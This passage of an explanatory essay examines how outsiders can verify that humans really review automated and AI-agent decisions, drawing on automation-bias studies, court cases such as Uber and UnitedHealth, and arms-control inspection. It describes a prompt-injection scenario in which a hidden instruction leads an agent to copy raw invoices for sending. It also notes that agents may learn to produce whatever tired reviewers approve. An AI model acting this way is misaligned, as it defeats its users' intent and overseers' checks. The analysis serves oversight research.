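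The formula measures how much the person changes the pattern of outcomes. That is a defensible definition of causal influence, but a poor test of whether the person was paying attention. An approver who tosses a coin gets the maximum score, as the bottom row shows. A careful reviewer who always agrees with the machine gets no credit, so Alvarez, in the top row, might have studied all 1,000 drafts and agreed with every label.

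The measure also works badly for a simple approval step. If the agent only ever proposes "send", *Y* never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about Alvarez's decision. Alvarez would score 1 after refusing three emails in a hundred, or even one in a thousand. Douer and Meyer's general formula avoids this by conditioning on everything the machine observed and computed, as well as its recommendation. If the agent had privately marked 30 emails as doubtful and Alvarez refused exactly those 30, the score would drop from 1 to 0. An outsider who cannot see the agent's internal records cannot tell which score is right.

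The model is more useful for predicting when a human role will be nominal. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A person makes the final decision, using the system's advice as well as possible. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's score fell below 20%. The score was the same for human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop versions of the system, as long as time pressure played no part. The calculation assumes that the person knows how good the machine is and that neither the person nor the machine changes over time.

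*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with how people behaved and how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better machine to help them. They relied on the machine too little, so their responsibility scores were higher than the model predicted. A higher score can therefore come with worse decisions.

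### Override rates and time per decision

Most operators are more likely to have two simpler figures: the share of proposals the approver refuses or changes, and the time each decision takes. An outsider can misread either, and an operator that knows about the audit can improve all of these measures without improving the review.

| Measure | Innocent explanation for a bad figure | How an operator could produce a good one |
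|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The agent seldom proposes anything bad | Tell approvers to refuse 3%, or send them obviously bad drafts |
| Time per decision | Alvarez already knows the client and the document | Add a compulsory delay before the button works |
| Responsibility score | Alvarez checks carefully and agrees | Reverse some recommendations at random |
| Seeded-test score | The planted emails were borderline | Warn the approvers, or have an AI model answer for them |

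Aghion and Tirole noticed that counting overrides can also mislead because subordinates censor themselves. If the agent has learned that Alvarez never lets a contract go to a personal address, it will stop proposing such emails. Alvarez's override rate will fall to zero because Alvarez's judgement now shapes every draft.

A study of people reviewing AI-written code shows how hard these figures are to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, for up to about six months each. A reviewer could approve a change, ask for corrections, or only comment. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The override rate at the end was therefore 5.6% if only requests for corrections count as overrides,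 or 57.6% if comments count too.

The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. This figure includes the time proposals spent waiting in a queue, so an auditor could not conclude from it alone that people had become more careful. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end, which suggests that they spent less effort on each one.

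Yu and colleagues think the reviewers most likely became habituated and stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code. However, the agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Planting the same known faults early and late in the period could have distinguished the two explanations.

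Patterns within the data are more informative than averages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of what the agent did. If Alvarez spends nine seconds each on one-line replies and thirty-page contracts, Alvarez probably isn't reading the contracts. A script could make review times rise with complexity, but an ordinary compulsory delay would not.

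### Do experts do better?

Claude Code's testers had no special knowledge of the code in front of them. The best evidence on whether specialists are harder to mislead comes from medicine, because researchers there have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, presents one experiment as the clearest. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, though, and a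 real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases might soon lose its users' trust.

Training in how to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT advice available to one of the two groups, and the physicians in that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so AI errors can mislead people even when using the AI is optional.

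An expert may also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* separately scored how the trainees classified a breast image and what treatment they recommended. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee classified the image correctly, the trainee still changed the recommended treatment to fit the AI's estimate 19.4% of the time. An auditor who tested only whether these trainees could recognise the problem would have overestimated their influence on the patient's treatment. A seeded test should therefore record whether the bad email would have gone out, as well as whether Alvarez noticed something odd about it.

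The bias is not universal, however. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers, who review a mammogram after a first opinion has been given. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from an AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting it raised more false alarms. The second readers were specifically assigned to check another opinion, which may have kept them sceptical.

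Following the machine can also be the right decision. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* had radiologists diagnose brain scans alone and then with help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. The help changed the diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, and 104 of those changes were corrections. An observer who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones the AI had changed. Recording the person's own answer first shows which answers changed, and the email firm could do the same. Alvarez could note who should receive a document before seeing the recipient that the agent proposes. An auditor could then compare the two, although Alvarez would have to do part of the agent's work.

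### Does approving weaken the approver?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents, and not just carelessness by the people in these studies, wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users must supervise the agent while trying to finish a job. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that approving becomes a reflex. Over months, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to notice mistakes in it. If companies then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer will accept.

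The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's finding that detection fell from 17% to 5% supports the claim about reflexive approval, at least within a single session. The claim about lost skills relies more on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. If it occurred, it would be a serious problem for an outsider, because a rising approval rate would be a symptom of it.

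They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent expects the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. This explains why approving is harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it better. Clearer explanations may not solve the problem either, they argue, because people seldom read explanations closely and an explanation can create false confidence.

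Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better display can help reviewers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers, divided among four displays, each judged 12 requests.

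| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the likely consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

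More information was associated with far fewer unsafe approvals. Whether organising the information helped further is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the organised one, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Somebody also has to supply the statement of consequences. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that detects violations, it found 89.2% of them, so a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

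Another response is to ask people to make fewer, more important decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as a budget, and compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred and approves a malicious one among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends that they decide at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and also review whole batches. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, take low-risk actions without asking, and ask about risky ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, so this response is more a remedy for the problem they describe than a rebuttal.

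If the email firm's two approvers reviewed only the 120 emails a day that go to new recipients, they could spend up to eight minutes on each instead of 24 seconds. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* could rise for the emails that matter most, while Alvarez would stop pretending to decide on the others. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. A seeded test with a bad step hidden in a plan would be better evidence, because users might reject many plans over taste and still miss the dangerous ones.

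People may also control an agent outside the approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary read its approval requests less closely. These developers would look negligent to an auditor who tested only the prompts, although some may have stopped the agent well before it requested approval. An auditor can see past interruptions only if the firm recorded them, and just 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

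Approving a plan protects the client only if the agent follows it. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers often assume an agent will follow its plan. The invoice scenario shows how an agent can stay within a plan's wording while defeating its purpose. The gateway would have to enforce the approved plan as strictly as a signed mandate.

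## How have courts and regulators tested claims of human decision?

A court has to rule for one side even when the evidence is inconclusive, so it relies on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses in that case. An auditor, by contrast, can call the firm's claim undecidable if they cannot tell whether Alvarez read an email. Courts can also order an operator to hand over documents, which the email firm's client cannot do. Judges have used the burden of proof and these orders to decide whether a person or a program dismissed a driver, refused a loan or ended a patient's care.

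### When is a decision "solely" automated?

In the European Union, the legality of a decision can depend on whether a human made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 would not cover most of the email firm's messages, since sending a contract to Smith is not usually a decision about an individual.

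The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to say that a person took part. If a single click were enough, a company could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities are meant to prevent this. Under them, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. This tests whether the reviewer has real authority, but it leaves open how much evidence a company has to produce.

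The GDPR also lets people ask a company whether it made an automated decision about them and request meaningful information about the logic involved. People with no access to the system therefore have a right to some disclosure, though the company writes it.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers received a notice and had no personal contact with the company, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber described the decisions as final, with no possibility of reactivation, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

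Uber told the courts that people had made the decisions to close drivers' accounts. It said that software flagged possible fraud, specialist employees then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021. According to Pitane Blue, a transport news site, the drivers' unions objected that the court had placed too much of the burden of proof on workers. The objection seems fair, because drivers can show a court the messages they received but not what happened in an office in another country.

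The Court of Appeal overturned the finding about human review, according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, quotes the court as finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had made the decisions remotely, at an office in Kraków, without giving the drivers an opportunity to be heard. It had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

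The drivers won because Uber, which knew what its reviewers had done, had not given the court enough evidence that their work was more than symbolic. This does not prove that the reviewers were careless, and the two experts in Kraków may have spent an hour on each driver. Their notes might have helped Uber's case. A list of flagged drivers whom they had cleared would have been better, since it would have shown that a person's judgement could change the outcome.

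The drivers therefore won this point with evidence from the lowest level of access, mainly the messages they had received and the absence of any conversations. Compulsory disclosure came afterwards and worked poorly. The court refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case. Uber did not comply with the order to explain its decisions, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty equal to less than ten minutes of Uber's revenue that year. The drivers' union, ADCU, announced the penalty in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

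According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers, whose appeal also succeeded, wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. Scores complicate the legal question because a person can take the final decision after a score has already determined the outcome.

### A score that settles the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed that problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score had been calculated.

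In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU's own summary describes this kind of scoring as prohibited in principle, so SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would need to rely on one of the exceptions.

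The decisive evidence was a pattern in the outcomes. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU said that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog points out, the CJEU relied on that description. It did not examine any bank's files or question any loan officers.

Near-total agreement with a score, such as a 97% approval rate, does not show that staff were careless. But the SCHUFA ruling concerns what determined the outcome, not how careful staff were or how long the loan officer spent on the file. Douer and Meyer's entropy measure captures something similar.

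This makes the test easier for an outsider to apply, because refusal rates at each score are easier to obtain and interpret than evidence of what a loan officer was thinking. But the banks hold the figures, and the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A lender could also weaken the pattern without adding any human judgement, by combining the score with other automated factors.

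In February 2025, in a case about another credit-rating company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or regulator. The court or regulator, rather than the company, then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether the tests and treatments on a bill were ones that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they weren't, a Cigna doctor signed off on the refusal to pay. According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

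The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, or 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to deny 50 requests at once. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, so the figures are very strong evidence that the doctors were not reviewing individual cases.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool, not AI, that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment. This does little to show that a doctor made the decisions, though it may be a good argument for automating them.

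Patients could not have calculated the average, since each received only one refusal, approved by a doctor. The evidence came from leaked documents and former employees. Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Cigna was still contesting the case in September 2026. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) discusses it alongside a larger case against UnitedHealth.

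### What UnitedHealth has had to disclose

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Potter describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023 and seek to represent everyone whose care UnitedHealth stopped funding in this way.

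UnitedHealth's policy documents told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those points, but let the patients sue over that promise. The case therefore depends on whether the people UnitedHealth named really made the decisions, a question much like the one about the email firm.

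In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group relies on sworn statements by employees to argue that only physicians may deny care. naviHealth has about 122 physicians in this role. The company says they judge each case individually and do not rely on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. The coordinators do use nH Predict, partly to set the dates on which they review whether a patient's care should continue.

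Even if all of this is true, nH Predict could still have a good deal of influence. A physician sees only the cases that a coordinator refers, and the program helps determine when the coordinator looks for a reason to refer one. The coordinators may also have had little freedom to disagree with the program. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with staff at risk of discipline if they missed it. (On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients.) A nurse in that position would have a strong reason not to extend a patient's stay, even though she had the right to do so.

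The best-known figure in the case, the reversal rate on appeal, is weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. A reversal also suggests that a decision was wrong without indicating who made it. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, but that increase doesn't indicate who made the decisions either.

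The patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), attached a list of their original sources to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*. The sources were the Senate's findings, reporting by the medical news site STAT, information from three former naviHealth employees, and conversations with over 150 people who believed that nH Predict had caused them to lose care. The former employees knew the process from inside, but most of the 150 people could describe only its results.

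To pursue their case, the patients needed discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. UnitedHealth proposed to begin with only the named patients' cases, but the court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then resolved most of the remaining discovery disputes.

| Material the patients requested | Ruling | What it could help to show |
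|---|---|---|
| Design goals of nH Predict | UnitedHealth must produce it | Whether the company meant the program to replace physicians' decisions |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who recommend care | UnitedHealth must produce it | Whether staff could disagree with the program |
| Names and contact details of staff who ended coverage | Required for 300 patients | Who took part, and whom the lawyers can question |
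| Records and membership of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board | UnitedHealth must produce them | Who supervised the program |
| Projected savings on this care from buying naviHealth | UnitedHealth must produce them | Whether the company expected the program to reduce care |
| Source code, rules, data and medical guidelines behind nH Predict | UnitedHealth may withhold them | How the program calculates a prediction |

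The last ruling hurts the patients' case less than it might seem. The source code would show how nH Predict arrived at 19 days, but not whether a physician would have accepted 25 days. Pay and discipline records are better evidence of that, and nobody could obtain them by testing the program.

If the 300 patients in the sample are chosen at random, and the evidence shows that a physician really decided every one of their cases, the sampling rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of all cases that a physician did not really decide. UnitedHealth has also agreed to disclose how many notices it issued to end patients' coverage. With that number and the number of physicians on duty, the patients' lawyers could calculate the most time that a physician could have spent on the average case.

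By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced over 5,500 documents, or nearly 55,000 pages. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the court later gave the company until 29 April to deliver what the March order required. The public filings reveal much more about the volume of these documents than about their contents. In July, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Seal* (2026) permanently sealed one filing. Discovery may therefore give the patients' lawyers a good view of who decided, while other outsiders must rely on what emerges in open court.

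No court has yet ruled on whether physicians or nH Predict made the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue as a class, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended an earlier deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to the rest. The judge also let UnitedHealth add a defence that limits lawsuits that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. If that defence defeats the patients' demand for damages, the case could end without a finding about who decided.

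### Who loses when the evidence runs out?

At trial, the patients will have to prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise. If the evidence leaves it equally likely that a physician or the program decided, UnitedHealth wins. Uber, by contrast, lost in Amsterdam when the evidence about its reviewers was inconclusive. Equally inconclusive evidence could therefore lead to opposite outcomes in the two courts.

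The burden of proof has already limited what the patients can see. The court rejected their request for documents about two other kinds of facility because a UnitedHealth employee had sworn that the company did not use nH Predict there, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The statement may well be true, but the court relied on the operator's own account of where it used its program, which is the kind of claim that outsiders find hardest to check.

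An operator can decide in advance to keep records of what its reviewers did, which is a good reason to place the burden of proof on the operator. Companies may respond by producing paperwork that makes symbolic review look thorough. Courts would then need other evidence, such as the testimony of former reviewers.

### People posing as AI

Some companies have made the opposite claim, crediting AI with work that people did. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misleadingly said the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

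Bloomberg had already reported in December 2023, citing Presto's SEC filings, that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of the company's orders. Listed companies must describe their business in these filings and face penalties for lying in them, so mandatory disclosure revealed a fact that drive-through customers could not have discovered.

Nate, a start-up with a shopping app, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on retailers' websites. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Nate's founder with fraud, alleging that workers at a call centre in the Philippines had completed the purchases by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero. As in the Presto case, customers saw the same result whether a person or the software did the work.

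A hidden workforce is probably easier to expose than a hidden script. Workers need wages, managers and a place to work, which a script that clicks "approve" for Alvarez does not, and each worker is a potential witness. An auditor can use payroll records to check a claim of human review. If an operator says that 40 people review its decisions but pays only four, the claim is false. Even if it pays all 40, they may be clicking without reading, as Cigna's doctors apparently did.

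### What regulators ask operators to show

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out criteria for meaningful review in its guidance on AI. Reviewers must actively check a system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh the recommendation against all the available data and consider other relevant factors.

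Under the guidance, if reviewers usually agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may class their decisions as solely automated. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, much as the Amsterdam ruling did. It is fairer than a limit on the agreement rate, because a reviewer who agrees 99% of the time can still pass by showing how they assessed the output. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the guidance's central idea into UK law by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", although it also relaxed the restrictions on many such decisions.

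Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but the Act does not generally require a human in the loop. However, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

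Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that authorities and users can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Most systems' logs do not have to name a reviewer or record what the reviewer saw, but logs for remote identification systems must identify the people who verified each result. An investigator would then know whom to question, though a name in the log is not evidence that the person looked at the face.

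A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and software that helps dismiss workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators will be able to demand the logs, so they will not have to rely on leaks as the reporters who investigated Cigna did.

However, the logs may no longer exist when somebody needs them. The AI Act requires companies to keep them for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Lokken's family sued more than a year after UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care, and the court has since ordered the company to produce documents going back to January 2017.

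## What has arms control been able to verify about procedures?

UnitedHealth disclosed pay records and staff names because a court ordered it to, but no court can make a nuclear-armed state hand over its launch procedures. States can check each other's promises only through agreed inspections or spying.

Most experience with arms control verification comes from counting objects. Under New START, the last treaty to cap the US and Russian arsenals, an inspector could pick a missile at a base. The host exposed the missile's front section, with a fitted cover over each warhead, and the inspector counted the covered shapes. If Russia had declared four warheads and the inspector counted six, the declaration was false. These inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear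 War*, 2026). A promise such as "a person will decide on every launch" is harder to check because it describes how people will act during a launch, and launches are rare.

### A pledge to aim at nothing

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May, so that their countries' missiles would no longer be aimed at each other. Their *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, contains no provision for inspections.

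The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how the United States removed the old targets from its strategic missiles. Three of the four types held no targeting information. The computers in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the United States set them to points in the open ocean. Either country could restore its old targets in "seconds to minutes".

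An inspector could not have told where a missile was aimed by looking at it, because a missile looks the same whatever its target. The inspector would have had to read the guidance computer's memory, which holds some of a nuclear force's most sensitive data. Even a perfect reading would have been out of date as soon as a crew loaded a new target. To confirm the pledge for a whole day, inspectors would have had to watch every silo and submarine continuously.

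Neither side allowed such verification. Outside observers could not confirm the new targeting, according to *Strategic Detargeting* in The Moscow Times. Some Russian analysts had already warned that detargeting was "not verifiable at all", the newspaper reported in *Nukes Without Targets*. In September 1994, the two presidents' *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* declared that "important steps" towards detargeting had taken place, but the public evidence for this was the operators' own word.

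Supporters said the detargeting pledge had symbolic value and would make an accidental launch less dangerous, because the missile would not reach a strategic target. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disputed the second point. He said that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically revert to their previous targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Outsiders could not settle that disagreement either, because it concerned how the missiles' software behaved.

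In May 1997, Yeltsin unexpectedly announced in Paris that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a much larger concession and much easier to verify.

### Missiles that need hours to launch

Advocates of "de-alerting", including Blair, wanted physical changes that would make missiles take longer to launch. The options differ in what an inspector could see and in how quickly a crew could undo them. The times below are rough.

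| Step | What an inspector could see | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the target | Nothing, without reading the guidance computer | Seconds to minutes |
| Pin open a switch so that the motor cannot ignite | A pin in the silo | Hours, because a crew must visit each silo |
| Remove a part, such as the guidance unit | A gap in the missile, and the part in storage | Hours to days |
| Store the warheads at another site | Missiles without warheads, and a locked store | Days to weeks for a whole force |

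This kind of check works if undoing the step takes longer than the interval between inspections. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and two crews, and each crew needs six hours to put the warheads back on one missile. Restoring the whole base would take 150 hours, or just over six days, and an inspector who visited daily would find at most eight missiles ready. If the missiles had only been detargeted, all 50 could be ready within minutes of the inspection ending.

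De-alerting also comes closer to guaranteeing human involvement than detargeting does. If a missile cannot fly until a crew drives to the silo and bolts on a warhead, software cannot launch it alone. But the crew might be carrying out an order that an officer approved without thinking, on a machine's advice. An inspector who saw the missile without its warhead would know that people had to act before a launch, but not whose judgement they would be acting on.

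The proposals had other problems. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol without giving away its position. In a crisis, each side might rush to restore its missiles first, which the other could mistake for preparation for an attack. Clinton and Yeltsin promised to "deactivate" the weapons that the START II treaty was due to eliminate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, but the treaty never came into force. Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles* reported that after Yeltsin's slip in Paris, his foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, hinted at talks on removing warheads.

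### How a seal checks conduct

Inspectors do check some rules about conduct. Under nuclear safeguards, states promise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they will not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In practice, the agency has to know whether anyone has secretly moved fuel out of, say, a storage area, although its inspectors are there for only a few days a year. It can use seals and cameras:

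1. The state declares what material it holds and where.
2. Inspectors count the items and measure some of them to test the declaration.
3. They close the container with a wire and a seal. The inside of a common type of metal seal has a unique pattern of marks, which the agency photographs beforehand.
4. A camera in a tamper-evident case takes pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to move the material.
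5. When the inspectors return, they examine the wire, compare the seal's pattern with the photograph and review the pictures for gaps or undeclared movements.

If everything matches, the earlier measurements still hold and the inspectors don't have to repeat them all. If somebody has broken the seal, the inspectors measure again.

The timing follows the same logic as de-alerting. Turning separated plutonium into a bomb could take weeks, so the agency aims to detect its diversion within about a month. Low-enriched uranium needs far more work before it can be used in a weapon, so the goal for detecting its diversion is a year.

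A state can remove an inspector's seals, but it cannot easily hide that it did. In December 2002, North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled its inspectors. The agency could not stop this, but it was publicly known within days.

Inspectors can check the rule "do not move this material without telling us" by seeing whether a seal is intact, because the rule does not depend on who moved the material or why. They would need those facts to verify a rule that a person must decide. A seal on a warhead store could show whether anyone had opened the door, but not whether a president, a colonel or a computer had originated the order.

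### How managed access checks a site full of secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to cover sites with more secrets than a fuel store. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may manage the inspectors' access.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before its inspectors reach the country. The state must soon begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, to keep evidence from being removed unnoticed. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the inspection and how much access the inspectors have inside it. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection may then last up to 84 hours.

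During those hours, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals that the treaty restricts, so that the test does not reveal a company's recipes. If the host keeps the inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion in another way.

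Inspectors can therefore check the rule "do not make nerve agents here" by testing residues in a pipe, which a laboratory can identify without learning much else about the factory. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the method has been tested less than its detailed rules suggest. Inspectors have rehearsed it in exercises and use forms of managed access in routine visits to chemical plants.

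Managed access would work poorly for verifying a claim about human decisions. It lets the host protect its secrets by removing papers and logging off computers. Nerve agent residue remains on equipment after these steps, but a decision procedure consists largely of what is in the papers and on the computers, so the same steps would hide the evidence.

### When inspection exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states have often failed to reach arms control agreements because inspection must reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If even the least intrusive inspection that would detect cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

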